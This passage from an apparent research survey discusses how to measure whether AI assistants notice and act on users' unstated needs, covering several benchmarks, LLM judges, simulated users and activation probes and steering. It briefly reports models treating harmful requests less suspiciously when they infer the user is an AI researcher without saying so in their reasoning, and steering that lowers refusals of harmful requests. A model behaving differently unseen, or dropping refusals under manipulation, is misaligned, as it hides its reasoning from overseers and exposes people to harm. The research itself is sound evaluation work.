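The knowing-doing rate detects only the first kind of failure, because a company that overspends on protection seldom runs out of stock. Grok would rank best on this measure and Claude worst. The rate also partly reflects how severe the trouble was. All four models ran short more often in troubled weeks they diagnosed correctly than in ones they missed (34% versus 19% for Claude), presumably because severe trouble is easier to notice. Sea freight takes three weeks, so a shortage may result from a decision made before the trouble was visible.

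### How much of the loss is due to acting

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures were mostly in acting. The skill score alone can't establish this, because the reference is also better at interpreting the dashboard, so a model that misread the symptoms would score badly too. Their conclusion therefore depends on the detection results, which show only that the models named the right conditions.

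Naming a condition is a small part of what the decision requires. The reference also estimates how severe the condition is and how long it will last. DeepSeek's purchases would have made more sense if the canal had stayed closed for months, and the instructions warned that some closures last a long time. Claude's refusal to order may have come from a mistaken belief about when the trapped units would arrive. In both cases, the model may have failed because it had a wrong belief about something the grader didn't check.

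One way to find out would be to ask the models for probabilities each week and give those probabilities to the reference's planner. If the planner did well with a model's probabilities, the model's own losses would be due to how it acted. Another way would be to add the reference's probabilities to the dashboard and see whether the models' costs fell. STOCKTAKE doesn't include either experiment.

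In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran both kinds of test on simpler games. Their models repeatedly chose between two moves against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers used a probe to estimate the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity, then worked out the best move given that estimate. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

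The researchers also put the estimate in the prompt. This strongly changed which moves the models chose but did not consistently increase their winnings, partly because the models tended to favour a particular letter when choosing between "A" and "B". These results show a failure in acting more clearly than STOCKTAKE does, because the researchers measured the belief in enough detail to calculate what it was worth. But the games are much further from anything a user would ask for.

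Supplying a belief can also help some models and not others. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, models had to predict an unknown user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of other films. Each user belonged to one of four types. Telling a model which type it had itself judged most likely improved the predictions of several models, but the gains were modest and uneven. In a medical task, the larger models often recognised that a patient was exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but did not reliably allow for this when judging how urgent the case was.

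### From stock to people

STOCKTAKE's general design would suit tests of how an assistant helps a user. A tester can compare the assistant with a policy that sees the same evidence and with a simple rule that ignores the user's particular needs, and can record what the assistant believes as the conversation goes on. The results show that an assistant could describe a user's problem correctly and still serve them worse than the simple rule would. The figures are weak evidence of how often assistants do this.

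Nobody can say exactly how bad unwanted sympathy is for a tired shop owner. In STOCKTAKE, the model gets a price list, and everyone agrees that a lower total is better. With people, the tester has to choose the penalties, and changing one can turn a fault into the best policy, as it did for the timid assistant. The tester could ask people to rate the outcomes and then report results for a range of penalties.

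Written explanations are also an uncertain guide to what a model believes. Deb and Krishnan treat them as showing the least a model has kept track of, because it may leave things out. But a model might also write an explanation that played no part in its decision. Both the requirement to explain and the instructions, which describe all six conditions and their symptoms, may improve noticing. The detection rates of 84% to 88% are therefore closer to how often a model would detect a condition if asked directly than to how often it would notice one unprompted.

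The reference also has the advantage of using the true probability of every change in the hidden conditions, while the assistant gets only a description in words. Some of the gap in skill may come from the assistant not having those numbers. A tester could give them to the assistant, or make the reference estimate them from a sample of earlier conversations.

Finally, people react to what an assistant does, whereas the port stays congested whatever the model orders. People's needs also don't fit a fixed list of six. *BED-LLM* (2025), which tests how well models choose questions to ask, notes that a closed set of possible user preferences may be hard to define. Its film recommendation task instead represents each user's taste as a paragraph of text.

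### A fair reference for a simulated user

A tester can use a simulated user to control some of what varies in real conversations. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models* (2026) uses a simple case in which a user repeatedly chooses among flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed, hidden weight. An assistant that works by explicit calculation updates its estimates of those weights after every choice, so it can serve as a benchmark for a language model that sees the same choices.

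A tester could write two versions of the shop owner. One doesn't know about the voucher bug and would want to hear about it. The other has a colleague fixing it and doesn't want the distraction. Suppose each version appears in 50 of 100 conversations, and the owner mentions a colleague working on the code in 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. The assistant loses 3 points for staying silent when the owner doesn't know about the bug, and 1 point for mentioning it when the owner does.

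The colleague comes up in 40 conversations, and only 5 of those owners don't know about the bug. The best policy is to stay silent in all 40, which loses 15 points. In the other 60 conversations, 45 owners don't know, so the best policy is to mention the bug in all 60, which loses another 15. The reference loses 30 points in total. An assistant that ignored the clue and always mentioned the bug would lose 50, and one that knew which owners were unaware of the bug would lose none. Using zero as the baseline would penalize assistants for 30 points they couldn't have avoided losing.

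The tester could then run the test in three ways: with the ordinary conversation, with the reference's probabilities added, and with the owner's true situation added. Suppose an assistant loses 50 points in the ordinary version. If it loses about 30 once it has the probabilities, its main problem was forming the belief. If it still loses 50, it can't or doesn't use the belief. The version with the true situation would help show whether the assistant has trouble only with probabilities or fails to act well even when it is certain.

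The tester can write the owner's messages using Samanta and colleagues' method, which gives the simulated user the next fact to reveal and private notes on the user's manner. The assistant sees only the finished message. To keep the comparison fair, the reference must also work from that message. If it used the tester's private label "has a colleague", it would have an advantage whenever the simulated owner was vague. The tester could use a classifier to look for the clue in the text, measure the classifier's error rates and include them in Bayes' rule.

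Allowing the assistant to ask questions makes the calculation harder. In a short exchange with a few permitted questions, the tester can still calculate the loss from each question and each possible answer. Free conversation has too many possibilities to list, so the reference would become an approximation.

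## Scoring responses to unstated needs in ordinary conversation

Nobody can calculate the best reply in a free conversation, but a tester can decide beforehand what the person needs, leave it out of the request, and check whether the reply addresses it. The test must be hidden from the assistant, because a model told to look for unstated needs will probably look harder than it would for an ordinary user.

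### Writing the rubric before the reply

Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, built a test of this kind in which language models play four roles.

| Role | What it does | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Chooses which detail the user reveals next and writes the rubric, the rules for scoring the reply | The user's background and hidden goal, and the conversation |
| User | Writes the user's messages | The user's background and manner of speaking, and the Planner's orders |
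| Assistant | Replies | The conversation only |
| Judge | Scores the reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail | The conversation, the rubric and the reply |

The assistant never sees the rubric, so it can't tailor its replies to the scoring. Harfi and colleagues also withhold the description of the user's manner from the Planner and the judge, so that a reply doesn't score well just for matching the user's tone. The Planner has to write the rubric before the assistant replies, and it may release only one main detail per message, because if the user revealed everything at once, the assistant would only have to read a list.

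In one conversation, the user asks what usually goes into a design review package for a small streetscape when the design is 60% complete. The user adds that some drainage markups and notes on design clashes are still missing because the coordinator is away this week. According to the rubric, a good reply recognises that this absence leaves nobody in charge of the missing work and puts the schedule at risk. A general offer of further help always fails. Qwen3.5-397B passed because it suggested labelling the drawings as provisional, keeping a log of known issues and warning the client that the next stage might take longer. GPT-5.5 earned a partial pass because it also suggested a log but otherwise mostly supplied the checklist the user had asked for.

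The test has 198 conversations with 624 scored turns. Harfi and colleagues generated each conversation once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. They then gave 16 models the same transcript up to each scored turn and judged only the next reply. The conversations are variations on just 25 scenarios, with users who speak in different ways, so they cover fewer kinds of need than their number suggests.

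### After the user says the job is done

On 201 early turns, the assistant has to infer a need from one detail, as in the streetscape example. On 232 middle turns, it has to combine several details. On the remaining 191, the user has said the task is finished, and the assistant has to add something useful based on an earlier detail. For example, a user preparing an installation writes that the final packet will go out tonight and that they will load the hatchback after work tomorrow. One good reply recommends packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. A reply that only praises the plan and wishes the user luck fails.

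The table gives the percentage of turns that seven of the models passed.

| Model | Early | Middle | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

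Harfi and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on six standard tests of science, general knowledge, coding, mathematics and instruction following. The average correlation was 0.80 for early turns and 0.86 for middle turns, so those inferences largely track general capability. The correlation was only 0.51 for turns after the task. Kimi K2.6 is close to GPT-5.5 on several of the standard tests, but it passed a fifth as many of these turns and did slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o.

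Some of the drop in correlation may be noise. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the turns after the task, and when scores are that close together, small errors can change the ranking. The gap between Kimi and GPT-5.5 is too large for noise to explain. The standard for a pass was lower on these turns than on the others, so stricter marking doesn't explain the low scores. The models also don't seem to have forgotten what the user told them, since scores for 15 of the 16 did not clearly fall as the relevant detail got further back in the conversation.

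For eight of the models, 44% of failures after the task were pleasant sign-offs with no substance, and 45% were repeats of finished work.

People might prefer an assistant that stops when they say they are done, so Harfi and colleagues tested whether the extra help was welcome. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite its replies with the rubric in its instructions, then showed raters the old and new versions without saying which was which. The raters preferred the new version in 80% of the 144 comparisons where they had a preference, and in 70% of those where the old version had already passed.

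This is decent evidence that such help isn't usually a nuisance, but it comes from eight raters and one model, and it covers only the turns after a task. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and they had to choose which reply was "more helpful and proactive", which favours the reply that offers more.

### What a failed turn leaves open

Kimi may have failed to connect the hatchback with packing, or it may have connected them but decided that a user who was finished wanted no more advice. To improve Kimi, a tester needs to know which of these happened, but the score is the same in both cases.

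Harfi and colleagues conclude that the weakness after a task is "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling", because Gemini could write better replies when it had the rubric. But this doesn't show that Gemini had noticed the need before it saw the rubric, because the rubric described what a good reply would contain as well as instructing the model to offer it.

The score also can't detect when an assistant says too much. Every scored turn contains a need that, according to the Planner, the assistant should address, so a model that always adds a specific suggestion loses no points for it. Detecting this fault requires conversations in which the assistant should stay silent.

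### Grading the need apart from the solution

*Mem-PAL* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives separate grades for understanding a need and for proposing a solution. The researchers used a language model to invent 100 Chinese users, each with about nine months of device records and conversations with an assistant. The user raises each topic with a short question that leaves out two needs, which the assistant is supposed to infer from the user's history.

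In one task, the assistant writes out the user's full requirement, and GPT-4 checks whether it includes the needs the user left unstated. In another, the assistant receives the full requirement and picks the two of eight possible solutions that best suit the user, so a bad choice can't be due to overlooking part of the requirement.

Huang and colleagues tested one language model with several ways of storing and retrieving the user's history. The two scores use different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

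| What the model has of the user's past | Restating the need | Choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| A running summary | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| MemoryBank, an earlier memory system | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Relevant past sessions | 29.3 | 33.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' own memory system | 32.5 | 38.3 |

The scores mostly rise together, but the running summary and MemoryBank score almost the same on restating needs and differ by more than four points on choosing solutions. A single combined score would not show where they differ.

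These scores don't fully separate noticing from acting. To choose well, the assistant must also infer from the history what this user tends to like, so both scores depend on how well it models the user. In the restatement task, the assistant is also told to state the need, so the task doesn't test whether it would notice the need unprompted.

### Passing the task and missing the person

When an assistant fails to meet a need the user has stated, it is less likely that the assistant failed to notice the need. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Each simulated user has a card, hidden from the assistant, describing how that user likes to be helped. The judge counts a need only if the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. A separate score records whether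 the assistant completed the task.

The assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet in 2,014 (43.8%) of the 4,594 coding conversations that ended with a working program and had a score for needs. The rate was 22.3% for a professional who wanted detailed, typed code and 66.7% for a user who wanted plain language. One partly met need was enough for a conversation to count, so many of these failures were small, and the models' average scores for needs in coding were between 83 and 96 out of 100. In one case, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 responded to a need but made a mistake in meeting it. It wrote a correct program and worked through an example to the right number, but wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand.

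Other failures came from doing too much. Some mathematics students wanted hints so they could attempt the problem themselves, and others wanted a demonstration. All 20 models were better at giving demonstrations than hints. GPT-6 Luna set up the whole problem for a student who wanted a hint, leaving only the final calculation. The student got the right answer but lost the chance to work it out.

The health results come closest to separating noticing from responding. A good consultation includes certain enquiries, and the task score measures how many of them the assistant covered, which depends on realising what the patient hasn't said. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than MiniMax M3 for meeting patients' stated needs (98.5 against 80.1) but lower for covering those enquiries (41.0 against 62.3). All 20 models covered more with a well-informed, forthcoming patient than with a reserved one who was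 short of time.

A pleasant reply can still miss what a person needs, just as a working program can. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that reply through a talking avatar, using 216 video clips of people speaking. Human annotators had recorded what each speaker needed and which words, sounds or movements revealed it. On a scale from −3 to +3, every system averaged above zero for the quality of its replies but below zero for addressing needs that showed in the speaker's face, gaze, head movements or gestures.

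### Needs hidden in long projects

In a long project, a need may depend on something the user said weeks earlier. *π-BENCH* (2026) has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a law trainee, a pharmacist and a marketer. Each user works with the assistant over 20 sessions that share files. The tasks contain 524 requirements that the user doesn't mention at first, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session.

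The assistant meets each requirement unprompted, asks a specific question about it, or waits until the user brings it up. The proactivity score is the share of requirements in each task that the assistant meets unprompted or asks about. The completeness score is the share of checklist items that the assistant has fulfilled by the end. Because the user eventually brings up anything the assistant missed, an assistant that waits to be told can still score well for completeness.

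Seed2.0 Pro anticipated more of what users wanted than Kimi K2.5, scoring 58.4% for proactivity against 43.1%, but did less of the work correctly, scoring 52.1% for completeness against 61.6%. One of the widest gaps between the two measures was in preparing legal matters for handover to a colleague, where the nine models averaged 38.1% for proactivity and 84.1% for completeness. They could usually draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials, obstacles and follow-up work.

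The models asked about only 8% to 12% of the requirements, so most of the difference between the models came from how many they met unprompted.

The researchers also removed the earlier sessions from some tasks and retested three models. Proactivity, which measures anticipating needs, fell by an average of 9.5 points, while completeness, which measures carrying out the work, fell by 2.5. The design limits the drop in completeness because the user supplies missing details with or without the history. Models may still do worse when they learn those details late. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that models did substantially worse when users revealed or changed what they wanted over several messages than when they stated everything at the start.

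The proactivity measure in *π-BENCH* still combines noticing with acting. When the user has to raise a requirement, the assistant may have missed it or may have noticed it and said nothing. An assistant can also meet a requirement by habit. For example, one user wants links to the official version of each research paper, and an assistant that always includes those links would get credit without having learned anything about that user.

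### A scoring sheet

A tester could keep the advantages of these designs and score each turn on three questions instead of one.

| Question | Possible answers | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Was silence the right choice? | Yes, no, or either would do | The user's situation and wishes, which the tester settles before the test |
| Did the assistant show that it had seen the need? | Yes, no sign, or it saw a need that isn't there | A specific mention, question or action in the reply, or a specific mention in any visible reasoning |
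| Was the action suitable? | Suitable, too little, too much, or the wrong kind | The reply and any changes the assistant made |

"Silence" here means not addressing the need, though the assistant may still reply to the rest of the message. The next table applies the sheet to the user with the hatchback and adds a version in which the user has asked the assistant to stop giving advice.

| What the assistant does | Silence right? | Need seen? | Action |
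|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user luck | No | No sign | Too little |
| Mentions the packing order in its reasoning, then wishes the user luck | No | Yes | Too little |
| Suggests a packing order | No | Yes | Suitable |
| Suggests a packing order after the user has asked for no more advice | Yes | Yes | Too much |
| Wishes the user luck after the user has asked for no more advice | Yes | No sign | Suitable |

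ProactBench would fail the replies in both of the top two rows. Suppose two assistants each fail 60 of 100 such turns. One mentions the packing problem in its reasoning in 45 of those failures, and the other in 5. The first mostly needs to learn when to speak up. The second may need to get better at noticing, but the sheet can't show that, because an assistant can notice something without writing it down.

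If a reply shows no evidence that the assistant noticed the need, the tester should record "no sign" rather than "missed", because the assistant may have noticed it without mentioning it. To find out more, the tester can ask about the need directly in a fresh copy of the conversation, or use a probe to look for it in the model's internal activity. A vague remark that the user may have forgotten something should also count as "no sign", because otherwise assistants could earn credit by adding one to every reply.

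Different judges should score noticing and acting, because a judge who likes a reply may score it higher on both. Huang and colleagues had one model compare whole conversations, once for how well the assistant understood the user's requirement and once for how well its solutions matched the user's preferences. Their memory system beat the version with no history in 478 of 826 comparisons on the first measure and 480 on the second. The preferred conversations may have been better in both respects, but the judge's overall preference may also have influenced both results.

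### How far to trust the judge

In ProactBench, GPT-5.4 plays the Planner, the user and the judge. Harfi and colleagues compared its scores as judge with the majority view of human raters on 45 turns. GPT-5.4 and the raters gave the same score on 29 turns and disagreed about whether the reply passed on only three. That is enough agreement to compare models over hundreds of turns, but not to trust the score of a single reply.

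The choice of judge also affects the results. On a sample of 50 conversations, with partial passes counting as half, GPT-5.5's lead over the next-best model after the task was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first each time, but GPT-5.4 may favour replies from its own family of models. PersonaChatBench has a similar weakness. GPT-6 Luna did most of the judging, and GPT models took the first four places for meeting users' needs, with Luna itself fourth.

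Judges seem to agree more when the question is narrow. In *π-BENCH*, the judge decides whether the assistant met or asked about a single requirement, stated in a sentence or two. Three experts who reviewed 120 task runs disagreed with only 1.5% of the judge's decisions. This is another reason to split a general verdict into smaller questions.

*Hear2Act* (2026) makes success easier to check by having the assistant choose among 11 options, such as flights, when three unstated needs determine which one fits best. But a wrong choice doesn't show whether the assistant failed to discover a need or discovered it and chose badly.

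Agreement between judges also doesn't show that the need was real. The human raters in ProactBench read the Planner's rubric before scoring, so they were checking whether a reply met it. If the Planner had invented a need that few people would have, the raters and the judge could still have agreed perfectly.

### How far to trust simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing users. Assistants succeeded more often with the simulated users. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction.

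The error from using simulated users varies, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied customer service tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

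Deng and colleagues checked their simulated users and judged 95.7% of the conversations valid, averaged over five of the six subject areas. The check covered whether the users followed their cards and kept to the facts of the task, so it doesn't show whether they behaved like real customers or patients.

Real people could supply what the simulations lack, using a version of the method Ickes developed for testing how well people read each other. After an ordinary conversation with an assistant, the user would reread the transcript and write down what they had wanted at each point and whether they would have welcomed hearing about it. The tester could then answer the question about silence from the user's account, at least for needs the user was aware of. The shop owner didn't know the voucher bug existed, so the tester would have to tell her about it afterwards and ask whether she would have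 wanted to hear about it.

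## Looking for the need inside the model

If an assistant says nothing about packing the hatchback, its visible reasoning may not show whether it noticed the problem. *User awareness in frontier models* (2026) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher, for example by treating potentially harmful requests with less suspicion, but rarely mention this in their reasoning. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it noticed something it didn't mention.

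### How a probe works

As a language model reads a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from these numbers. To train one, researchers take messages for which they already know the answer, such as whether the sender wants criticism, and record the activations just before the model starts its reply. They then find the weights that best separate the two groups:

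P(wants criticism) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant.

A probe can score well without detecting a need. With thousands of activations and only a hundred or so messages, it may find a pattern by luck, so researchers also train it on randomly shuffled labels to see how accurate luck alone can make it. A probe may also just detect particular words. If everyone who wants criticism writes "blunt", the probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent what anyone wants. To rule this out, researchers test the probe on wordings absent from its training data and compare it with a classifier that only counts the words in each message.

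### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used all these checks on messages from people sharing something they had made. The messages came in pairs with the same last line, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Just before that line, the sender expressed pride in the work in one message and asked for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings each for the pride and the request, training the probe on seven pairs of wordings and testing it on the eighth.

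In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 36 layers, the probe was 74% accurate at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. The best score with shuffled labels at these layers was 61%, and a classifier based on word counts was 48% accurate. When Kwon used messages whose wording revealed the answer, the probe was 100% accurate even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main test therefore suggests that the model infers the sender's wish as it processes the message. The probe also reached 100% on five other models, with word counts again at chance.

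One remaining worry was that only the people who wanted criticism had given an instruction. Kwon wrote another set in which the people who didn't want criticism also gave one, such as asking the model just to celebrate with them. The probe's best accuracy on four models was still 96% to 100%, compared with 69% for word counts.

The replies were less reliable. The table shows how often each model respected a wish for recognition by not offering feedback. The last column shows the result of steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it writes.

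| Model | Ordinary reply | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models clearly show the failure. Size doesn't fully explain it, since Mistral-7B does well and is no larger than two of those three.

A program scored the replies by looking for phrases that offer feedback. To check it, Kwon and two independent raters judged 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. The independent raters' agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. By majority vote, steering raised the share of replies respecting the wish from 71% to 100%, so the effect doesn't depend on the program.

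The sender's wish did affect the replies of the three failing models, which offered feedback to 35–43% of people who wanted recognition and 68–80% of those who wanted criticism. Some of the offers seem harmless. One reply included a request to read the sender's short story and an offer of feedback, which is reasonable when somebody writes "here it is" and attaches nothing. Kwon does not claim that withholding feedback is always right.

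### When the sender only hints

In a harder version, the sender never says what they want. They mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for recognition, or that it is going in their portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes identified the intended wish with 87% to 95% accuracy on the six models, but predictions from word counts were 65% accurate, so the wording partly revealed the wish.

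*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) offers a way to compare such results. Like STOCKTAKE's skill score, it uses the share of the gap a probe closes between a simple baseline and the best possible score. If the best possible score is 100%, Kwon's probes closed 63% to 86% of the gap for hinted wishes. In another test, people described a difficulty and hinted that they wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes scored 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for a word-count baseline, so they closed only 33% to 67% of the gap. This test is probably closer to the shop owner's remark about being up since four, and the evidence that models notice such a need is weaker.

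The birthday messages are also warmer than the portfolio ones, so a probe might detect warmth rather than the need. Kwon trained a probe on warm messages of both kinds and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, so warmth doesn't explain everything but may explain part of the result on Llama.

Probes on two pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants identified the stated wishes with 99% accuracy. In these models, the ability to recognise the wish seems to come from pretraining, while later training seems to determine how often the assistant respects it.

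Word counts are a weak baseline, however. A separate classifier that captures the meaning of sentences could also tell that a person asking for blunt criticism wants criticism. Kwon's probes show that the model has processed that meaning, but not that it uses it to determine its reply.

### Releasing a belief or installing a behaviour

Steering is meant to test whether the information can affect the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon took the probe's weights at layer 30 as a direction and added it to the activations at that layer. Half strength raised respect for the wish from 65% to 82%, and full strength raised it to 98%. Anything stronger made the replies incoherent. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect, though at least one came close.

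Kwon had to search for a direction and a layer that worked. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, choosing them on half the objects and testing on the other half gave similar results. For the other four models, Kwon chose the layer using the same messages that measured the effect. The improvement also faded in longer replies. Qwen2.5-3B, steered towards recognition, offered feedback in 3 of 24 short replies but in 17 of 24 when it could write about twice as much, so it had mostly postponed the feedback.

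Among people who had asked for criticism, the same steering cut the share who got feedback from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% on the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. At full strength, steering can therefore override an explicit request. It may have replaced the model's belief about what the person wanted, or it may have suppressed feedback directly. Kwon favours the first explanation because the steering direction is almost unrelated to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, but the latter direction is a noisy estimate from few replies. Either way, steering produced behaviour that didn't match the person's wish, so its success with people who wanted recognition doesn't prove that it made the model act on a belief it already had but wasn't using.

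A plain instruction to respect the sender's wish worked nearly as well as steering, at 93%. A vague reminder to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the figure from 65% to 45%, so telling an assistant to be more attentive can evidently make it help too much.

Kwon also reports several tests that failed. In one, Kwon predicted in advance that models that respected the wish would have a closer link between the sender's intent and the model's choice of opening words, but the results were inconclusive. For sympathy and solutions, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one. Steering worked for people who explicitly wanted to vent, raising Qwen2.5-3B from 70% to 98%, but word counts could identify 79% of those messages. Most of the evidence that models recognise a wish and fail to act on it therefore comes from one kind of wish, in three small models.

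Removing a signal is a better test of whether a model normally uses it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote matched conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. The more a hint changed the activations, the more it tended to change the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the three models tested, deleting the direction associated with a hint could reduce the hint's influence, often by more than an instruction to ignore demographics did, so the models had been using the signal. The signal might still represent an interest in a topic rather than a belief about who the user is. Removing one hint's effect without disturbing another's worked much better for some models and traits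 than for others.

Kwon did not run the equivalent test, removing the direction for recognition in conversations where the model already respects the wish. If the model then began offering feedback, that would be good evidence that its restraint had depended on what the probe detected.

### Traits and moods

Research on probes for users' traits shows that a high score can easily mislead. In 2024, researchers presented a prototype dashboard meant to let people see and change what a chatbot had assumed about them, and reported probes that could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat. A follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions for the same four traits in several open chatbots.

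Garg reanalysed the 2024 results. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. It scored so high because language models had played the users and written their messages to reveal the trait. Garg concludes that one can't tell from these scores whether the model forms a picture of its user.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a related problem with probes trained on artificial cues. They studied 13 user attributes, including education, intent and perceived emotional state, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly implied an attribute scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of this drop may come from a change in how answers were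 scored, since the probes were compared with the attribute in the prompt for artificial prompts, but with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user for natural conversations. The result is still a good reason to be careful with Kwon's probe, which was trained on templates. That probe correctly classified 23 messages written without a template, but Kwon wrote all of them.

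Holmov and colleagues therefore trained their own probes on natural conversations, using the model's multiple-choice answers as labels. These labels suit the purpose because they reflect the model's own representation of the user, which may be wrong. They also used steering to change that representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, but also 37% of those about other attributes. Shifting the perceived intent behind harmful requests from hostile to harmless reduced refusals from 98% to 62%, while changing the perceived gender had about as much effect as steering in a random direction. This suggests that the model's representation of the user can affect what it does for them, though the method again adds a signal rather than removing one.

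*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that probes identified the emotion in what users wrote more accurately than the models did when asked, though the gap shrank as the models got larger. The probes had been trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any, so some of the probes' advantage may come from that training and not from information that was in the models but missing from their answers.

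### Sorting errors by what the probe finds

A probe and a model's output on the same item can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to planning puzzles this way in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked models from the Qwen3.5 family whether candidate answers were valid, and used a probe to predict the correct verdict from the models' activations. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts.

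| Probe | Model's verdict | Name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Successful | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | Externalisation failure | 32% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Latent absent | 18% |
| Wrong | Right | Spurious | 16% |

The paper reports the shares for the two kinds of error, and the other two shares follow from the overall accuracies. An assistant that had information about a need but didn't use it would fall in the second row, and one that missed the need would fall in the third.

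If the verdicts were unrelated to what the probe found, the table would show 33%, 33%, 17% and 17%, and the actual results are almost identical to these. This could mean that the models had useful information but barely used it when they answered. It could also mean that the probe had learned, from correct labels, to combine the activations in a way that the models never do.

A useful diagnosis should also predict what will help. Huang and colleagues expected that giving a model the facts it needed would mostly correct the items where the probe had found nothing. It corrected 14.3% of those items and 12.2% of the externalisation failures, which is no real difference, so their categories describe the errors but didn't predict which ones extra information would fix. The models were also only stating a verdict, so the externalisation failures are closer to failing to name a fact than to failing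 to act on one.

### Needing a tool and calling it

A tester can establish whether a model needs a calculator separately from whether it decides to use one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They had each model answer every question ten times without help, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. They then offered the models a calculator or a search tool. The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they needed, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

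Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a model needed a tool and another to detect whether it was about to call one. Both often worked, though need was harder to detect for factual questions. In the two models they traced in detail, most errors were cases where the need probe was right but the model's action was wrong. At the point where the model chooses its next word, the directions the two probes learned were also almost unrelated, and the same was true in a 70-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the main problem is turning knowledge of a need into action.

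In a further test, the probe for need determined whether the model called a tool. The last column below, calculated from the full set of questions, shows how often a model would be wrong if it never called a tool.

| Model and task | Usual errors | Probe decides | Never calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
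| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Most of Qwen's improvement on arithmetic could have come from just taking the calculator away. Llama's results are much stronger evidence that the activations contain useful information about need, because the probe does far better than a fixed rule.

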